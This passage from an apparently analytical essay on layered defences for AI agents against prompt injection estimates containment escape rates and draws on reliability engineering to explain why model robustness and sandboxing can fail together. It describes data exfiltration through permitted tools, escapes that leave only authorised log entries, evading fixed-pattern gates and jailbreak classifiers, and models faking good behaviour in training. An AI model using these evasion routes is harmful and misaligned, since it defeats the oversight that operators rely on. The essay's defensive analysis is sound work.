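A company can't confirm a very small *c* by waiting to see whether anything escapes. If it observes *n* independent compromises and no escapes, it can be 95% confident only that *c* is below about 3/*n*. Showing that *c* is below 1% takes about 300 compromises, and showing 0.01% takes about 30,000. At 500 compromises a year, the office company would need 60 years to reach 30,000. With the robust model it would need 600 years, because fewer compromises would test the containment each year.

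Some escapes also leave little trace. Anthropic warns that when planted text causes an agent to send data through a permitted tool, the log records only a successful, authorised call. Strong isolation can make escapes even harder to detect. Corporate security teams found that their monitoring software couldn't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine, and Anthropic's remedy so far is to let administrators retrieve event logs afterwards.

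Testers can get an answer sooner by starting with the access a compromise would give them. The company gives them everything a hijacked assistant would have, including its tools and permissions, and asks them to get the sales figures out. Each attempt counts as a compromise, so 300 failed attempts would be decent evidence that *c* is below 1% against people of that skill. Testers are also more likely than chance attackers to notice a permitted route such as the file-sharing service. The result would apply only to the version they tested, and a more capable model could find something they missed.

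### Where a very small escape rate is a fair assumption

Treating *c* as close to zero makes sense when a compromised model can do very little. For example, a model that reads invoices might have no tools or network access and be able to return only an amount and a date in a fixed format. An attacker can make it return the wrong amount, which is in-boundary harm, but can't make it send the company's files anywhere.

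Claude.ai's code execution comes fairly close to this. The code runs on Anthropic's servers in a container that lasts one session and cannot access files on the user's computer. Anthropic considers the possible damage minimal, but the same isolation limits what Claude can do there.

A company can still justify a small *c* for an agent with more access if it has closed off each kind of failure. It would need to use isolation software with little code exposed to attack and install fixes promptly. The agent's permissions would have to specify accounts and operations as well as addresses, and ordinary users shouldn't be able to switch the controls off. Testers with a hijacked agent's access should have tried and failed to get data out.

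The office assistant doesn't meet that standard. It has to write to outside suppliers and to a folder that other assistants read, so even a perfect sandbox would leave those permitted routes open. An estimate of 1% is easier to defend than 0.01%, and the company should probably assume more than 1% before any testing. The estimate should be higher still for a coding agent with an open internet connection and a developer's credentials.

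There is currently no good basis for assuming that *c* is small when a model with strong hacking skills runs for hours with reduced safeguards.

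## Whether the two layers fail together

Suppose attacks get past a company's model 1% of the time and past its containment 1% of the time. It is tempting to multiply the two rates and conclude that one attack in 10,000 gets past both. That is correct only if containment fails as often on the attacks that fool the model as it does on attacks in general:

P(both fail) = P(model fails) × P(containment fails, given that the model has failed)

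The last term equals containment's overall failure rate only if the two failures are independent.

The escape rate *c* is that last term, because it is a share of compromises. If a company had watched thousands of real compromises, its measured *c* would already include any correlation. In practice it will have to estimate *c* another way, such as by giving testers a hijacked agent's access. The testers' attacks may be easier or harder to contain than the emails that fool the model. Correlation also matters when the company changes its model, because better training changes which attacks reach the containment.

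### One cause, two failures

Engineers who design backup systems for factories and power stations have worked on this problem for decades. Their commonest tool is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. As Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, explain it, a share *β* of each layer's failures comes from a common cause that disables every layer at once, and the remaining failures are independent. If each of two layers fails with probability *p*, then

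P(both fail) = *βp* + [(1 − *β*)*p*]²

With *p* at 1% and *β* at 10%, this gives 0.1% + 0.0081%, or about 0.108%. Independence would give 0.01%, so sharing a tenth of the failures makes a joint failure almost eleven times as likely. The escape rate is then 10.8%, although containment tested alone fails only 1% of the time.

Adding more layers with the same weakness hardly helps. A third layer would lower the chance of total failure from 0.108% to 0.100%, whereas halving *β* would lower it to 0.059%.

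The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 includes a checklist of 37 questions for choosing *β*. It gives values from 0.5% to 5% for units that process signals, and from 1% to 10% for sensors and for devices such as valves. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that the scores seem arbitrary. The values describe industrial hardware, so a company can't simply borrow one for a language model and a sandbox. The beta-factor model also assumes that the layers have similar failure rates, which may be far from true here.

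The prompt that an employee pasted into Claude Code is a good candidate for a common cause of failure in both layers, because injection training, CaMeL and Progent all trust the user. Someone who had measured each defence's failure rate against poisoned web pages and multiplied the rates would have badly underestimated this risk.

Chemical engineers deal with common causes of failure by not counting some layers at all. In layer of protection analysis, they estimate how often something will go wrong and how likely each safeguard is to fail when needed, then check whether the remaining risk is tolerable. *LOPA*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, counts a safeguard only if it is effective, auditable, and independent of both the event that started the problem and the other layers' components.

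By that rule, several AI defences would earn little or no credit as second layers. If the agent's own model drafts the monitor's policy, the two layers share a component. A second language model that reads the same poisoned email isn't independent of the attack. A network rule that permits only listed destinations would qualify, provided neither the agent nor the email can change the list.

Ee and colleagues use an accident to show that counting layers can be a badly misleading way to judge safety. In 1961 an American B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs, one of which began its detonation sequence. That bomb had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one, the break-up of the aircraft made two more ineffective, and only the fourth, a low-voltage switch, prevented the explosion.

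### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

Layers can also fail together even if no single event disables them all. Software engineers learned this in the 1980s, when some hoped to make critical programs reliable by having several people write versions of the same program and taking the majority answer. In 1986, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether such versions fail independently.

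Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. They were told not to discuss the work with one another, and each version had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million further tests and compared the answers with those of a program they had good reason to trust.

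Of the 27 versions, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. If the versions had failed independently at those rates, more than one would have failed on about 126 tests. Knight and Leveson found 1,255 such tests, including two on which eight versions failed.

Students at different universities had made the same mistakes. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one checked whether three points lie on a line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a line. Around half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people go wrong in the same places. They did not blame the specification or contact between the students.

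The experiment covered one problem, with short programs of 327 to 1,004 lines. Knight and Leveson concluded that redundancy may be less reliable than multiplying failure probabilities suggests, not that it is useless.

### Why hard cases are enough

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown that uneven difficulty can produce this result without any communication or common cause. For each input *x*, let *θ*(*x*) be the share of all the versions programmers might write that would fail on it. Two versions picked at random then both fail on *x* with probability *θ*(*x*)². Averaging over all inputs gives

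P(both fail) = (average of *θ*)² + variance of *θ*

The first term is the value we would expect if the two layers failed independently. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails 40% of the time, and under another, 60%. If someone picks the condition at random and tosses both coins, each lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%. Neither coin affects the other, and a pair of tails only indicates that the second condition probably held.

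A low failure rate doesn't remove the effect. In one of their illustrations, about 99% of inputs never cause a failure, and a typical version fails on only 0.02% of inputs. If the versions failed independently, a vote among five would cut failures more than 100,000-fold, but in the illustration it cuts them about 100-fold. Getting below one failure in a billion takes 17 versions, when five would be enough if failures were independent.

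Unlike two versions of the same program, a model and its containment each have their own pattern of difficulty. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) gives the version of the formula for unlike layers, which replaces the variance with a covariance. The covariance is positive when inputs that are hard for one layer tend to be hard for the other.

### Which attacks does training remove?

At a hypothetical company, 90% of attacks are easy to stop and 10% are hard. Within each group, the model and the containment fail independently.

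| | Easy attacks (90%) | Hard attacks (10%) | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model fails | 10% | 50% | 14% |
| Containment fails | 0.1% | 10% | 1.09% |
| Both fail | 0.01% | 5% | 0.509% |

Multiplying the two overall rates, 14% and 1.09%, gives 0.153%. The true rate of joint failure is more than three times that, and nearly all of it comes from the hard attacks.

The company now considers two kinds of training, each of which affects only one type of attack. The first cuts the success rate of easy attacks from 10% to 0.1%. The second halves the success rate of hard attacks.

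| | Compromise rate *q* | Joint failure | Escape rate *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14% | 0.509% | 3.6% |
| Training on easy attacks | 5.1% | 0.500% | 9.8% |
| Training on hard attacks | 11.5% | 0.259% | 2.3% |

Training on hard attacks nearly halves joint failure, while training on easy attacks lowers it by less than 2%, because containment was already stopping almost all of the easy attacks that the training removes. Training on easy attacks still looks far better on a benchmark, because it lowers the compromise rate by 64%, compared with 18% for training on hard attacks.

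With 10,000 attacks a year and the office assistant's costs, training on easy attacks prevents 891 compromises and saves about $668,000, mostly in clean-up. Training on hard attacks prevents only 250 compromises but saves about $5.1 million. A company that assumed *c* would stay at 3.6% would expect the easy-attack training to save about $7 million, about ten times the actual savings.

A buyer should therefore ask which attacks the training removes. The loss formula should use the escape rate among the compromises that the new model would prevent. A company can estimate this rate by collecting attacks that beat the old model but not the new one, replaying them against the old model inside its containment, and measuring what fraction escape.

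I would expect some correlation for the office assistant, but not necessarily as much as in this example.

An email's persuasiveness to a model has little to do with whether the network has an unguarded route out, so a random email that fools the model need not also exploit such a route. The two failures are probably linked by the attacker's skill, since someone skilled enough to fool a robust model is also more likely to have studied the product and found a permitted route such as `ping`.

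An attacker who can tell hard attacks from easy ones will send only the hard ones. In the example, 5% of hard attacks get past both layers, ten times the average for all attacks, and training on easy attacks does not change that rate.

### Layers with different weaknesses

Correlation can also work in the defender's favour. In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to versions developed with deliberately different methods, which can make different inputs hard for each version. They showed that this lowers the chance of joint failure, and that in theory the chance can fall below what independence predicts.

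Suppose the invented company's containment still fails on 1.09% of all attacks, but now on 1.2% of the easy ones and only 0.1% of the hard ones. Joint failure drops to 0.113%, below the 0.153% given by multiplying the two layers' overall failure rates. Neither layer has become more reliable on average, but joint failure is lower because containment is now strong against the hard attacks, where the model is weak.

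Something like this could happen if the most persuasive injections need long, elaborate text and containment limits how much outside text can reach the agent. The filters around Claude may benefit from a similar effect, because disguising an exchange to evade them tends to make the model's answers worse.

### What happened with gates on agent actions

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured how often different checks on an agent's actions miss the same dangerous ones. The test set had 1,119 labeled actions, 560 of which should be blocked. The checks were a set of 174 fixed rules, which look for patterns in an action's text, and four language models acting as judges. Yang assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent and gave each check the agent's proposed action.

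The table gives results for the rules paired with one judge and for two judges paired together. Alone, the rules missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions, and each of these judges missed 10.5%.

| Pair | Joint misses if independent | Actual joint misses | Multiplication-equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a judge | 1.4% | 1.3% | 2.06 |
| Two judges | 1.1% | 5.2% | 1.32 |

When a judge missed an action, the rules missed it too about 12% of the time, close to their usual rate. The second judge missed it 49% of the time, nearly five times its usual rate.

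The last column turns this into a count of layers. If *P* is the share of dangerous actions that every layer misses and *g* is the geometric mean of the layers' separate miss rates, the number of multiplication-equivalent layers is

*n* = ln *P* / ln *g*

This is the number of independent layers, each missing a share *g*, that would produce the observed joint rate. It is 2 for two independent layers and 1 for two layers that have equal miss rates and always fail together. If the miss rates differ, the minimum is somewhat higher than 1. The two judges therefore gave about as much protection as one and a third independent layers.

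Using judges from different companies helped little. A judge from OpenAI and one from DeepSeek, tested on part of the set, together amounted to only 1.26 layers under a stricter count that treats a request for human review as a miss.

Yang also found that an extra set of rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% on the stricter count. But the new rules stopped nothing more than the old ones when added to any three of the four judges, because those three together already caught every action that the new rules caught. Training a model on attacks that containment would stop anyway has the same problem.

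The miss rate depends a good deal on whether requests for human review count as catches. One judge asked for review on 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, and its miss rate was 1.4% if those requests counted as catches and 9.8% if they didn't. Where users approve nearly everything they see, the higher figure is probably closer to the true rate.

The encouraging result for rules rests on only seven joint misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 2.6%. Yang found no correlation, but the rules did not pass a test designed to establish independence. On cloud and infrastructure tasks, which the rules weren't written for, they missed 53% of dangerous actions. On another team's collection of risky commands, where every check missed most cases, the misses of paired rules and judges were only about midway between complete overlap and independence.

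No attacker adapted to the checks either. Anyone who knows the 174 patterns can word an action to match none of them, then try to get it past the judges.

Yang compared gates only with other gates and did not measure whether a model's trained resistance fails on the same attacks as a sandbox. This is the study's largest gap on the question of what robustness adds to containment. The results make it plausible that a robust model and a fixed network rule have fairly separate weaknesses, and that the weaknesses of a robust model and a language-model reviewer overlap much more. But this is reasoning by analogy, and a sandbox works differently from a list of text patterns.

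Testing may never show whether the two layers fail together in very reliable systems. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence when failure rates are extremely low.

### The same question with an adaptive attacker

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) did use adaptive attackers in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, though against jailbreak defences. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small and weakly trained open model, and attacked each separately with a program that searched for combinations of innocent-looking sentences to place before 100 harmful requests.

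They measured overlap with a correlation that is 0 when two sets of successes are unrelated and 1 when they match exactly. Excluding the one strong safeguard, pairs of safeguards scored between 0.49 and 0.65. Most of this overlap arose because some requests were easier to get answered whatever safeguard was in place, much as Eckhardt and Lee's theory would predict. Even two separate runs of the same attack on the model with no safeguard scored 0.62. Differences in difficulty between requests accounted for 71% or 83% of the overlap, depending on the method.

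Attacking the safeguards separately doesn't show whether one prompt can beat two of them. A prompt tuned to read fluently may pass a gibberish filter but gain nothing against a classifier for harmful meaning. Testing them separately also doesn't show what happens when someone attacks the whole system, where one layer can change the next one's input. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that estimates built up from single layers were too optimistic wherever the data were precise enough to tell. Such an estimate also predicted that the system would refuse 60% of harmless requests, but the assembled system refused 83%.

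The strong safeguard was a separate classifier, which cut the success rate of attacks from 74% to 3%. The same classifier let through 19% of attacks from a language model that rewrote its own prompts, even though this second attacker had a much smaller budget. Five of the other six safeguards made no clear difference to the first attack, so the seven layers amounted to little more than one.

Changing a model can also change how well a safeguard works if it reads the model's internal activations. One such probe blocked none of the optimised prompts on Vicuna and 49% on Llama 2, which has stronger safety training. Three safeguards that read only the prompt performed identically on both models. A developer that retrains a model for robustness should therefore retest any probe attached to it, including the kind Anthropic uses as the first stage of its filters.

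### Several kinds of training may count as one layer

A developer could try to get two layers from training alone by combining several methods. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines how much this would achieve, starting with ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. The chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion if their failures are independent, but 10% if their failures coincide perfectly.

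They then checked seven AI safety techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail. Three of the techniques fit easily into the way companies already train models. One rewards answers that people prefer, another rewards answers that an AI judge prefers, and the third uses a weaker system to supervise a stronger one. These three share almost all of their weaknesses. Each could fail if a model pretends to be well behaved during training, if its good behaviour doesn't carry over to new situations, or if judging an answer is about as hard as producing it.

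Some other combinations look better. Having two AI systems argue in front of a human judge might expose a model that is pretending, but could fail if the two systems collude. Adjusting a model's internal representations has roughly the opposite strengths. Dung and Mai think the two methods might cover almost all seven conditions, if developers can make them work together.

The paper describes its analysis as theoretical and exploratory, and it focuses more on catastrophic failures of highly capable systems than on poisoned emails. A tick in its table means a technique seems to avoid a weakness in principle. The paper leaves out monitoring and similar controls, but describes them as promising additions because they work so differently from training. That supports pairing a trained model with containment instead of relying on several rounds of similar training.

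### What makes layers diverge

The evidence is strongest for using different mechanisms in the two layers. Yang's fixed rules and language models overlapped far less than the language models did with one another. A persuasive email doesn't make a fixed check on a message's destination more lenient, but such a check adds little against attacks its designers didn't foresee.

Giving the layers different inputs should help too, although the studies here don't test it separately. If the office assistant reads the supplier's email and the monitor sees only the recipient and the labels on the data, the hidden text can't reach the monitor directly. The separation is incomplete because the attacker may still influence the action the assistant proposes. The separation is lost if someone later gives the monitor the full email to improve its decisions.

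Using different builders is the weakest of the three safeguards. Knight and Leveson's students worked separately at two universities and still made the same mistakes. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how people develop software would do little to reduce the faults that cause correlated failures. Ghanem points out that models from different companies are often trained on much the same public data, so changing supplier doesn't remove that overlap.

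AI-written software could make separate builders rarer still. Ghanem cites two experiments from 2026 that repeated Knight and Leveson's test with coding agents and again found many shared failures. If the office company has one model write its monitor and a closely related model review the code, the reviewer may miss the flaws that the writer tends to produce. A reviewer with a different background would help. So would a tool that checks the code against fixed rules, at least for the flaws those rules cover.
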